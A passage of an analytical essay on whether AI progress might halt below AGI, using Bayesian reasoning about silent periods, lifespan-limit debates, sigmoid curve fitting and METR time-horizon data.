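The reply is convincing when people make it before a machine passes the test. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a full score would not prove AGI, so its refusal in September did not move the threshold. A sceptic who discovers a test's faults only after a machine has passed it is harder to believe. But every test is a proxy for something, so someone who never says what evidence would be enough can use the reply forever, with the same effect as moving the threshold.

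Thresholds can also move down. If AI stalled permanently at 60 on the AGI Score, companies that had promised their investors AGI would have a strong incentive to say that 60 was what they had meant. Huang's billion-dollar app shows how modest a definition can be. If the threshold were lowered to fit the plateau, AI would count as having reached AGI and then levelled off, but only by definition. That result would be as empty as a ceiling below AGI created by raising the threshold.

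### AGI in hindsight

Brockman also said that in a couple of years people may look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with Astra. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) rates Astra only as "Proto-AGI" and reads Brockman's remark as a historical claim about a threshold that becomes obvious only in retrospect. He notes that the first smartphone began an era even though it lacked many features of today's phones.

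If that can happen, AGI may arrive and disprove a ceiling years before anyone knows it. Suppose AI stops improving in 2026, everyone believes there is a ceiling, and in 2036 historians conclude that the models of 2026 were AGI. They might have new evidence, such as an old model that does far more in a better harness than anyone had seen it do, which is plausible given the 37 points between Astra's two scores. Frontier capability, which counts only what systems have shown, would then rise in 2036 without a new model. Or the historians might have learned nothing new about AI and just apply the term "AGI" more loosely than people did in 2026.

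Hindsight helps least if progress has stopped. The first smartphone looks like the start of an era because better ones followed. If Astra and its contemporaries were the last advance, historians would have no better systems to compare them with, and would have to judge them by what people had achieved with them since.

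## How much does a long period without breakthroughs prove?

A quiet period can't prove that AI has halted, however long it lasts, but it can make a halt more probable. How much more depends on how probable a halt seemed beforehand and how surprising the quiet would be if more breakthroughs were still to come.

### The probability that progress has ended

Suppose AI has just made a breakthrough. Let p be the probability that it was the last one ever. Let S(t) be the chance that the next breakthrough, if there is going to be one, takes more than t years to arrive. If t years then pass in silence, there are two possible explanations. Progress may have ended, which had probability p and made the silence certain. Or the next breakthrough may just be late, which had probability (1 − p)S(t). By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the probability that progress has ended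 is the first figure divided by the sum of the two:

P(ended, after t silent years) = p / (p + (1 − p)S(t))

Let p be 0.2, and suppose first that breakthroughs have a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. At a rate of 0.5 a year, gaps between breakthroughs average two years, and S(t) = e^(−0.5t). Only 8 per cent of gaps last more than five years, so five years without a breakthrough raise the probability that progress has ended from 20 to 75 per cent. That probability reaches 95 per cent after about nine years.

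Now suppose that S(t) = 7/(7 + t). Half of all gaps end within seven years, but some last for centuries. The chance that a gap lasts more than five years is 58 per cent, so five years without a breakthrough raise the probability only to 30 per cent, and it takes 525 years to reach 95 per cent.

| Years of silence | Constant hazard rate of 0.5 a year | S(t) = 7/(7 + t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
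| 1 | 29% | 22% |
| 5 | 75% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 38% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 49% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 525 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the typical gap is longer in the right-hand column. With a constant hazard rate of about 0.1 a year, half of all gaps would end within seven years, as they do in that column. The probability after five years without a breakthrough would then be 29 per cent, almost the same as the 30 per cent in the table, but it would reach 95 per cent after 44 years instead of 525. The two assumptions differ mainly in how common very long gaps are, and we can learn little about that from a short history.

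The starting probability of a halt matters too, though less. With the constant rate of 0.5, someone who starts at 5 per cent needs about 12 years without a breakthrough to reach 95 per cent, and someone who starts at 50 per cent needs about 6. With the other form, they need 2,520 years and 126 years. So someone who starts at 50 per cent but thinks very long gaps are common needs about ten times as long as someone who starts at 5 per cent and believes in the constant rate.

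If p, the starting probability of a halt, is 0, the formula still gives 0 after a thousand years without a breakthrough. People who want to learn from the record therefore have to start by giving a halt some probability, however small.

The formula gives the probability of a halt. While capability is below the AGI threshold, a ceiling is at least as likely.

### Why very long gaps may be normal

Several different lines of reasoning lead to the form 7/(7 + t). One of them treats a breakthrough as a record, meaning an attempt that beats all earlier ones. Suppose researchers make one attempt a year to build a better AI, and the quality of each attempt is an independent random draw from the same distribution. After m attempts, the best one is equally likely to be any of the m, so the chance that it is among the first n is n/m. This is also the chance that no attempt after the n-th has set a new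 record. With seven attempts before the period without breakthroughs and one a year for the t years since, that chance is 7/(7 + t).

If there is no limit to how good an attempt can be, there is always another record to come, but the waits keep growing. The expected number of records in the first m attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 5 for 100 attempts and about 7.5 for 1,000. (The rule counts every improvement, however small. Requiring a minimum size, as the definition of a breakthrough does, would make the waits longer still.)

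The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed another way to estimate how long something will last. If you come across it at a random moment in its lifetime, the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If its age is a, the chance that it lasts more than t further years is a/(a + t). In 1993 Gott predicted with 95 per cent confidence that the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, would keep publishing for between 3.15 and 4,800 more years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that anyone could succeed with such a wide range. It suggests looking at the high probabilities that Gott's rule gives to very long futures, such as 1 in 5 that *Nature* lasts more than 492 further years and 1 in 20 that it lasts more than 2,337.

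Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies the rule to geysers and AI. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is likely (86 per cent by the formula). If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, one in the next hour would be a strange coincidence. The example assumes that both geysers will erupt again. An observer who thinks the second may be extinct also needs a value for p.

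For AI, the blog post starts from about seven years of rapid progress since 2019 and estimates a 22 per cent chance (1 − 7/9) that the trend ends within another two years. It uses the formula in the table, applied here to how long progress will continue. After seven years without breakthroughs, the same formula would give a 22 per cent chance of one within two years, so anyone who relies on it will predict that whatever is already happening will continue.

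The post calls this reasoning Lindy's law, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to go on lasting. Few people who quote the law say whether they mean the median or the average remaining lifetime, but the choice changes the result. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), on how long signals from alien technology might last, shows that if the expected remaining lifetime is always the same multiple of the present age, lifetimes follow a power law, in which very long ones are rare but far from negligible. Gott's rule is a borderline case. The median remaining lifetime equals the present age, but the average is infinite because a few lifetimes are so long. If the average equals the present age instead, the formula for a silence becomes S(t) = (7/(7 + t))². Five silent years then give a probability of 42 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes 54 years,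 compared with 525 under Gott's rule.

All of this can happen even if the hazard rate doesn't fall. Suppose breakthroughs come at a constant but unknown rate, with low rates more plausible than high ones and an average rate of one breakthrough every seven years. (Formally, the unknown rate has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/7.) Averaging e^(−rate × t), the chance of no breakthroughs in t years, over the possible rates gives 7/(7 + t). Each year without a breakthrough is evidence for two competing explanations, a low rate and a halt. The columns of the table could therefore describe the same world, as seen by someone who knows the rate and by someone who doesn't.

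### When the rules fail

For some processes, researchers can check which form is right. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) compares how long different species survive. If the extinction rate is constant, the number of survivors falls along a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. If survival follows a power law, the line is straight when both axes are logarithmic. Even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and cattle, fit the constant rate.

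AI has only a few past gaps between breakthroughs to plot. Suppose there have been ten, all shorter than ten years. The chance of this is about 93 per cent with the constant rate of 0.5 but only 0.5 per cent with 7/(7 + t), so the second form would look wrong. However, the chance is 39 per cent with S(t) = 1/(1 + t), which has the same shape but shorter typical gaps. Ten short gaps therefore can't rule out this form, and with it, reaching 95 per cent would take 75 years without a breakthrough.

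The record rule also assumes a steady number of attempts. If researchers make one attempt in the first year and double the number every year, they will have made 127 attempts after seven years and 4,095 after twelve. If progress hasn't halted, the chance of no breakthrough in the last five years is 127/4,095, or 3 per cent, so five years without one raise the probability of a halt from 20 to 89 per cent. The attempts aren't independent either. Researchers build on the best earlier work, which makes later attempts better and a long period without breakthroughs more surprising, but they may also use up the easy ideas first, which has the opposite effect.

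Gott's rule applies only if the observer arrives at a random moment. People who ask whether AI progress has stopped usually have a reason for asking at that moment, perhaps because a new model has disappointed them. They also know much more about AI than its age. Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law only for "conditions of true ignorance" and says that the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand what produces it.

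### Counting the years without AGI

The formula also applies directly to a ceiling below AGI. In that case, t is the number of years without AGI, counted from the start of the field and including years with breakthroughs, and p is the probability that AGI will never come.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asked how much a long period without success should affect forecasts of AGI. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that people usually treat as the start of AI research. Each year this person learns how much effort and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson then considered what this person should believe by 2021 about when AGI will arrive.

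The simplest answer uses Laplace's rule of succession. Applied to AGI, the rule assumes that each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and that every possible value of that chance is equally likely at first. After N failures in a row, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + 2). After 64 years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next year is therefore 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20 per cent. The chance of t further failures is 65/(65 + t), which is the formula in the right-hand column of the table with 65 in place of 7.

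Davidson rejected this calculation because of its starting point. Laplace's rule gives 1/2 before any failures, so someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year. Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious technologies that scientists have seriously tried to build, and preferred a first-year chance of about 1/300, though he thought anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable. Starting from 1/300, 64 years without AGI lower the yearly chance only to 1/364, which gives a 4 per cent probability of AGI by 2036.

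Calendar years may be the wrong thing to count, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson's central figure rose from 4 to 8 per cent when he counted research effort instead, and to 15 per cent when he counted increases in computing power. It rose because both were growing so fast that the years to 2036 would contain many more trials. He combined these approaches into an overall estimate of 8 per cent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 per cent.

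Davidson also gave an initial probability of 10 to 20 per cent to AGI being impossible. With p at 10 per cent in the formula, and Laplace's rule covering the case where AGI is possible, the chance in that case of the first 64 years all passing without AGI is 1/65, and the probability that AGI will never come rises to 88 per cent. If the first-year chance is instead 1/300, the chance of 64 failures is 82 per cent, and the probability rises only to 12 per cent. The first result is higher entirely because Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year.

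Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against it. In his framework, people who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5 per cent must have expected from the beginning that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. He deliberately left out how close AI seems to be to AGI. Someone who has used the systems of 2026 has better evidence than a count of years, and the person in isolation would presumably want to see those systems before deciding.

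### When progress becomes harder to buy

The hazard rate, here the yearly chance of AGI, may also change for reasons unrelated to past failures. A post from the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) argues that AGI will come "this decade or bust". The computing power used to train the leading models has grown more than fourfold each year, and this can't continue past 2030 because the world would run short of chips, electricity and eventually money. After that, progress must come mostly from better algorithms, and the easier ideas there will run out too. The post therefore expects the yearly chance of AGI to "crater", which is what it means by "bust", but not to fall to zero.

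*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, funding can't sustain the present growth in computing power beyond about 2029, and that repeating this decade's increase would then take until about 2050.

If this is right, a period without breakthroughs will prove much less after 2030 than before it. Suppose the hazard rate for breakthroughs drops from 0.5 to 0.05 a year. Five years without a breakthrough would then raise the probability of a halt from 20 per cent to only 24 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at the old rate. Reaching 95 per cent would take 87 years without a breakthrough. An observer who missed the slowdown would become confident of a halt far too soon. Sceptics could point to a decade of disappointing results, but people who still expected AGI would have predicted most of them.

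The hazard rate might not fall. A commenter on the podcast's post replied that algorithmic progress will speed up once AI can do the work of the best programmers. If so, a long period without breakthroughs would be more surprising than before, and stronger evidence of a halt. Observers need to know whether the hazard rate has fallen or risen before they can interpret a decade without breakthroughs, but much of their evidence for that is whether breakthroughs have occurred.

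A hazard rate can also fall so fast that a breakthrough may never come. If the rate starts at 0.05 a year and halves every decade, the total hazard over all future time is 0.72. The chance that no breakthrough ever comes is then e^(−0.72), or 49 per cent, and this chance should be included in p. Progress would halt permanently in nearly half of such worlds, though there would be no barrier and no date on which progress became impossible.

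### Patients who never relapse

Doctors also have to tell "never" from "not yet". Some cancer patients are cured, others will relapse, and for a while both groups are equally well. Statisticians deal with this by using the mixture cure model, which *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) traces to work by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. Let q be the proportion of patients who are cured, and S(t) the chance that a patient who is going to relapse has not done so after t years. Then

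proportion still well after t years = q + (1 − q)S(t)

The cured patients make up q of this total, so the probability that a patient who is still well has been cured is q / (q + (1 − q)S(t)). This is the formula for a halt in AI progress, with q in place of p.

But doctors can measure q. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients and cures 200, and the other 800 relapse at a constant rate of 0.5 a year. After five years 266 patients are still well, and after ten years 205. The curve is then almost flat at about 20 per cent, the proportion cured. If instead the share of the 800 who are still well after t years is 7/(7 + t), 667 patients are well after five years, 529 after ten and 298 after fifty. The curve is still falling at ten years, so doctors who called everyone still well at that point "cured" would be wrong about most of them.

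So a cure model needs a long enough study. In 1992 Maller and Zhou gave an exact condition for this, called sufficient follow-up, which requires that the longest possible time to relapse be no longer than the longest possible time the study follows a patient. When this holds and there are enough patients, the height at which the curve levels off is a reliable estimate of q. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) notes that nobody knows the longest possible time to relapse in practice, so researchers usually check the graph for a long plateau with many patients who are still well.

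A plateau on a graph can mislead, so statisticians have tried to replace judgement by eye with formal tests. One of Maller and Zhou's tests starts from the assumption that the follow-up is too short and checks for evidence against it. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) reports that they found this test can too often classify a study as long enough when it isn't. Other researchers have since designed tests that start from the assumption that the follow-up is long enough. But if relapses come at a constant rate, there is no longest possible time to relapse, so no finite study is strictly long enough. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* therefore proposes a test for follow-up that is "practically" sufficient.

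AI has one history, so it is like a study with one patient. Maller and Zhou's method would estimate the cured proportion at 100 per cent on every day before that patient relapsed and at 0 per cent afterwards. Applied to AI, it would give the result "halted" until the next breakthrough. More years of watching wouldn't help, because the method uses late relapses in other patients to estimate how late a relapse can happen.

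Other technologies could serve as comparisons. Astral Codex Ten describes how airspeed records rose through several generations of engine to about 3,500 kilometres an hour, then stayed there because nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to go further. But that pause may also be temporary, so it shows only how long one pause has lasted so far, not how long such pauses can last. Any conclusion could also depend on which technologies are judged similar enough to AI to count.

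### The record of 1997

Even thousands of cases may not settle whether there is a limit. Jeanne Calment died in 1997 aged 122, and nobody is known to have lived longer. *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan* (Dong, Milholland and Vijg, 2016) argued that human lifespan had reached its natural maximum. It used data on 534 people from France, Japan, Britain and the United States who had lived to at least 110. The highest age at death in each year rose by 0.15 years per year from 1968 to 1994 and then seemed to level off. From 1995 to 2006 it fell by 0.28 years per year, though the fall was not statistically significant (P = 0.27). The paper put the plateau at 114.9 years and the chance of anyone dying at an age above 125 in a given year at less than 1 in 10,000.

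The break in the trend rests on only 12 yearly maxima, from 1995 to 2006, and Calment's death near the start of that period tilts the line downwards. The reported slope and P value imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.8 to +0.25 years per year for the later trend. The earlier rise of 0.15 years per year lies inside that interval, so the second period on its own doesn't show that the rise had stopped.

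In June 2017 *Nature* published critiques by five groups of researchers. One of the critics, Maarten Pieter Rozing, said, "I think an extreme claim deserves extreme scrutiny" (Kwon, 2017, *Evidence for Human Lifespan Limit Contested*). Adam Lenart and James Vaupel warned against combining datasets from four countries when the datasets didn't all cover the same years, according to Medical News Today. Bryan Hughes and Siegfried Hekimi found no evidence that maximum lifespan had stopped rising, according to McGill University's *No detectable limit to how long people can live* (2017). Elsewhere, Newman and Easteal attributed the result partly to rounding errors and a mistake with logarithms, and found a limit that had been moving upwards (2017, *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*).

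The statisticians Holger Rootzén and Dmitrii Zholud studied survival after age 110 instead of following the record. In *Human life is unlimited* (2017), they analysed 566 carefully checked lifetimes using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for rare extremes such as the largest floods and storms. They found that people over 110 have about a 47 per cent chance of surviving each further year, however old they already are. If the risk stays constant, there is no age at which death becomes certain. They called human life "unlimited, but short", and expected the oldest person to die in the next 25 years to be between 119 and 128.

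Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018), in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, replied that this was almost their own conclusion. If people have a 50% chance of surviving each year after 110, a person of that age has less than one chance in a trillion of reaching 150, which is a "de facto limit" even if no age is strictly impossible. They proposed using "limit" for an age that nobody can possibly pass and "effective limit" for an age that people are very unlikely to pass. This distinction removes part of the dispute. But their 2016 paper said that the maximum lifespan is "fixed and subject to natural constraints", which is a stronger claim than that very old people rarely live much longer.

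They also cited three papers that used extreme value theory and found a finite limit. One, on 46,666 Belgians who died at 95 or older, put the limit at 115 years for men and 123 for women. Another, on 285,000 Dutch residents, gave maximum estimates of 125 and 124. The third put the limit for women at 125 to 128. By comparison with these large samples, Rootzén and Zholud had data on only a handful of people who lived past 115.

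Larger samples don't help if they contain the wrong people. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, a review that Rootzén and Zholud co-wrote, points out that most of the deaths in such samples happen around the age of 100, when the risk of death is still rising. A curve that fits those deaths well will continue the rise and arrive at a maximum age. From about 109, the risk appears to level off. The review combined data from several countries and estimated the limit three times, leaving out more of the younger people each time:

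| Youngest age included | Estimated limit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | about 135 | about 131 to 143 |
| 108 | about 147 | 133 to more than 180 |
| 110 | above 180, if there is one | about 131 to no upper bound |

In this range, each extra year of age roughly halves the number of people left to study. The most relevant deaths are therefore the rarest, just as very long gaps between breakthroughs are rare in the history of AI. Earlier work described in the review found that a test on pooled data would detect a limit below 130 more than 80 per cent of the time, but a limit below 140 only a little more than half the time. The test could therefore easily have missed a limit of 150.

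The claim that human lifespan has a fixed maximum near 115 now looks weak. *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* also found no population in which the risk of death rises rapidly after 105. That finding doesn't rule out a limit well above Calment's age or a slow rise in the risk. *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts* still describes researchers on both sides of the debate over whether a limit exists.

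Belzile and colleagues are especially critical of arguments from the time between records. The number of very old people keeps changing, and the waits would vary greatly even if it didn't. Rootzén and Zholud's figures show how little a long wait may prove. By their estimate of survival after 110, about one person in 10,800 who reaches that age will live longer than Calment did. They expected about 3,000 people over 110 to die between 2018 and 2042 in western Europe, North America and Japan if the numbers grow steadily. The chance that none of them breaks her record is 76 per cent, even though this model has no limit. If none did, someone who had put the chance that nobody ever will at 20 per cent would raise it to only 25 per cent. If the numbers grow exponentially, to about 18,700 deaths, the chance of no new record is 18 per cent, and going without one would raise that person's estimate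 to 58 per cent.

A longer period without a new record would be much more informative. *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections* (Pearce and Raftery, 2021) applied the same model to the growing number of very old people and estimated a more than 99 per cent chance that someone will break Calment's record by 2100. It put the chance that someone will reach 126 this century at 89 per cent, and the chance that someone will reach 130 at 13 per cent. If Calment's record still stands in 2100, the 20 per cent belief should rise above 96 per cent, unless the survival estimate or the population forecast turns out to be wrong.

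Demographers can give a date like this because they can count the people who reach 110 and estimate how long each is likely to live. Nobody knows how many attempts at the next AI breakthrough researchers will make by 2100, or how likely each one is to succeed.

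## Can the curve of progress reveal a ceiling before it is reached?

A period without breakthroughs is evidence of a halt only once it has lasted a while. Some forecasters hope to find a ceiling sooner, from the shape of the progress curve while AI is still improving. Many things that grow quickly at first, such as the number of cases in an epidemic, slow down as they approach a limit. If AI does the same, the slowing might show where the limit is.

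### The S-curve and its three numbers

The usual model for such growth is the logistic curve, the most common of the S-shaped curves known as sigmoids. If y is the level reached at time t, and y′ is the speed at which it rises, the curve obeys the equation

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

and has the solution

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Three numbers determine the curve: the ceiling L, the growth rate at the start k, and the date t₀ of the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. While y is far below L, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The bracket shrinks as y rises, and the inflection comes at exactly half the ceiling. Someone who knew that AI was following a logistic curve and could find the inflection point could therefore calculate the ceiling by doubling the level there.

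In principle, three exact measurements determine all three numbers. But real measurements contain errors, and the ceiling hardly affects the early part of the curve. At a level of 1, the growth rate has fallen by 10 per cent from its starting value if the ceiling is 10, and by 1 per cent if the ceiling is 100. To tell these two cases apart, an observer would have to know both the present and original growth rates to within a few per cent.

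Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate k and almost none about the ceiling L, while after the inflection the reverse is true. They also simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the case numbers as it spread. Until the real inflection arrived, the estimated one kept falling close to the date of the forecast. A forecaster who fits a sigmoid too early will therefore tend to find that the inflection is happening now. In July 2020 one peer-reviewed paper predicted that Covid-19 would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people in all. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases.

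### Two ceilings, one history

Better measurements would help if AI were sure to follow a logistic curve. But the bracket in the equation is only one way for growth to slow down. Sandberg and colleagues replace it with a general damping function H(y), which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling, and consider the family

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

where "min" means the smaller of the two values. Below half the ceiling, the second value is more than 1, so H is 1 and growth is exactly exponential. Above that level, H falls in a straight line to 0. Suppose the level starts at 1 and doubles every year until the damping begins:

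| Year | Level if the ceiling is 10 | Level if the ceiling is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 8 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 16 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 32 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 62 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 96 |

If the AGI threshold is 20, the middle column shows a world with a ceiling below AGI, and the right-hand column shows one where AGI arrives in the fifth year. The two worlds have the same history until the level reaches 5, so until then an observer could not tell which one they were in, even with infinitely many perfect measurements. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. In this family, the ceiling is not identifiable from data below L/2.

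Sandberg and colleagues chose this function for its simplicity, but they also give a realistic case. The first people to buy a new product are often enthusiasts. If enthusiasts behave differently from everyone else, nobody can tell from early sales how many other people will eventually buy it. The same would be true of AI if whatever finally limits it has no effect on today's systems.

A forecaster can always get a ceiling by assuming a logistic curve. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty" because it comes from the assumption. They also plot curves that are identical up to the inflection point and then level off at different heights, so even a correctly dated inflection may not show how high the ceiling is.

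### An inflection in June 2025

The best-known curve of AI progress comes from METR, an organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon, h, is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting the formula

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

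where t is the time a person needs, β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x) is the basic logistic function. At t = h the chance is one half. In 2025 METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It had also tried a sigmoid, and put the inflection far in the future.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), an ICML position paper from the University of Pennsylvania, reached a different result from a newer version of the same data. It fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of the 15 models that had led the field on release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper first circulated in February 2026. The paper interprets the rapid gains since late 2024 as the nearly straight middle part of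 an S-curve.

They also tried a model with two components. One is the base model, which improves with more data and greater size. The other is reasoning, the ability of newer models to work through a problem in steps before they answer, which developers have trained directly since OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In simplified form,

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where base and reasoning each follow a curve of their own, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. With sigmoids for both, the base component has its inflection on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning component on 6 June 2026.

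Because the components multiply, a new one can sustain growth as the old one levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections grows roughly exponentially, at a gradually falling rate, until the last inflection and then flattens. On this view, METR's trend could continue only if developers keep finding new components as powerful as reasoning. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the technology to judge whether developers will.

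They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average squared distance between each curve and METR's estimates. The last column gives the square root of this average, which is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
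| Two components, flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid has by far the smallest error, but it was the only curve fitted to minimise this error. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 20 per cent miss counted equally for every model. Without logarithms, the error depends almost entirely on the long horizons, because a 20 per cent miss adds about 1,000 to the sum of squares for a model with a horizon of 160 minutes and 0.01 for one with a horizon of half a minute. The last row also shows that the comparison means little. A pair of exponentials includes METR's single exponential as a limiting case, with γ₂ close to zero, so its error could not have been noticeably larger if both had been fitted by the same method.

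Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the fitting methods differ, and note that their two-component model has more parameters than METR's. They tested every curve on the data they fitted it to. The assumption that components multiply still needs checking, and two components may be too few. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and say that data alone can't rule out either.

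### What the next models scored

A logistic curve with its inflection in June 2025 levels off at twice that month's value. GPT-5, released that August, had a time horizon of about three hours on a later version of METR's test, so the curve's ceiling would be somewhere below six hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a few days after the last of the 15 models, scored 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which was two months older. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Even this result therefore didn't strictly rule out a ceiling just under six hours. By May, METR's estimate for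 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, written that month, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gave the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Second place went to years of official forecasts that the growth of solar power was about to level off, made while solar power kept growing. Third place went to United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stop falling. Alexander accepts that every exponential must end, but says it doesn't have to end at the moment somebody analyses it. Sandberg and colleagues found the same bias towards predicting an early end in their simulated epidemic.

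The criticism is valid for the single sigmoid but doesn't apply to the two-component model, whose forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026. Opus 4.6 also exceeded METR's old trend. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of three hours, a doubling every seven months gives 5.4 hours in February 2026, less than half the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6.

In a fair test, both sides would fix their curves in advance and be scored, using the same measure of error, on models neither had seen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes close. The research group fitted eight curves to the data up to a given date, scored their predictions for later models, and repeated this after moving the date forward by one model. Its main score covered the six months after each date. Progress had accelerated on three of four measures, and two straight lines described it best, with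 reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. One of these measures was the logarithm of METR's horizon, on which a straight line means exponential growth. The fourth measure, a set of programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But none of the eight curves was a sigmoid, so the disagreement between Alexander and the Pennsylvania team has yet to be tested this way.

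Even if an exponential clearly fit progress better than a curve that bends, that would be weak evidence against a ceiling. When the ceiling is 10 in the table above, an exponential forecast is perfect for 2.3 years, and a forecaster who predicted a bend would do worse in every comparison until then.

### A test that ends at 16 hours

The two forecasts separate in July 2026, but by then the leading models had already reached the limit of what METR's test could measure. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. If a model solves nearly everything, the test can't put an upper bound on its ability, and a horizon of 100 hours would look much like one of 1,000. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in January, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used the new set to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models, mostly within the old margins of error. But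 a month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as "nearly saturated". METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks.

If the line on METR's chart goes flat at around 16 hours, the chart can't show whether AI has stopped improving or the test has run out of hard tasks. Any test with a top score, such as the AGI Score, has this problem. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rose from 60 to nearly 100 per cent within a year, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). That score can barely rise further, even if AI keeps improving.

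In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus suggests getting round this by demanding more reliable success. METR also publishes the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. These horizons are much shorter than those at 50 per cent, so the existing tasks leave plenty of room to measure further progress, and a 95 per cent threshold would leave even more. But progress at 50 per cent may not show up at 80 per cent. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50 per cent, while its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

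### Flat, steady or steep

Even with an endless supply of hard tasks and no measurement error, METR's chart would not show how fast general ability is rising, because general ability has no natural scale. A test can show that one model is better than another, but how much better depends on the units.

Five of METR's estimates, as Lee gives them, show this when converted to two other scales. The first is the number of times the horizon has doubled since GPT-3.5. The second is a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour, calculated from METR's formula with β set to 1.

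| Model | Release | Horizon in minutes | Doublings since GPT-3.5 | Chance on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.5 | 0 | 1% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 | 3.0 | 6% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 | 6.3 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 180 | 8.5 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 720 | 10.5 | 92% |

All three columns list the same models in the same order, but they show different patterns. Progress measured in minutes accelerates sharply, with the last step alone adding 540 minutes, three times as much as all the earlier steps combined. Progress measured in doublings is fairly steady, at between two and four a year. On the last scale, progress is levelling off, with a gain of 35 points in the eight months before GPT-5 and 17 in the six months after it.

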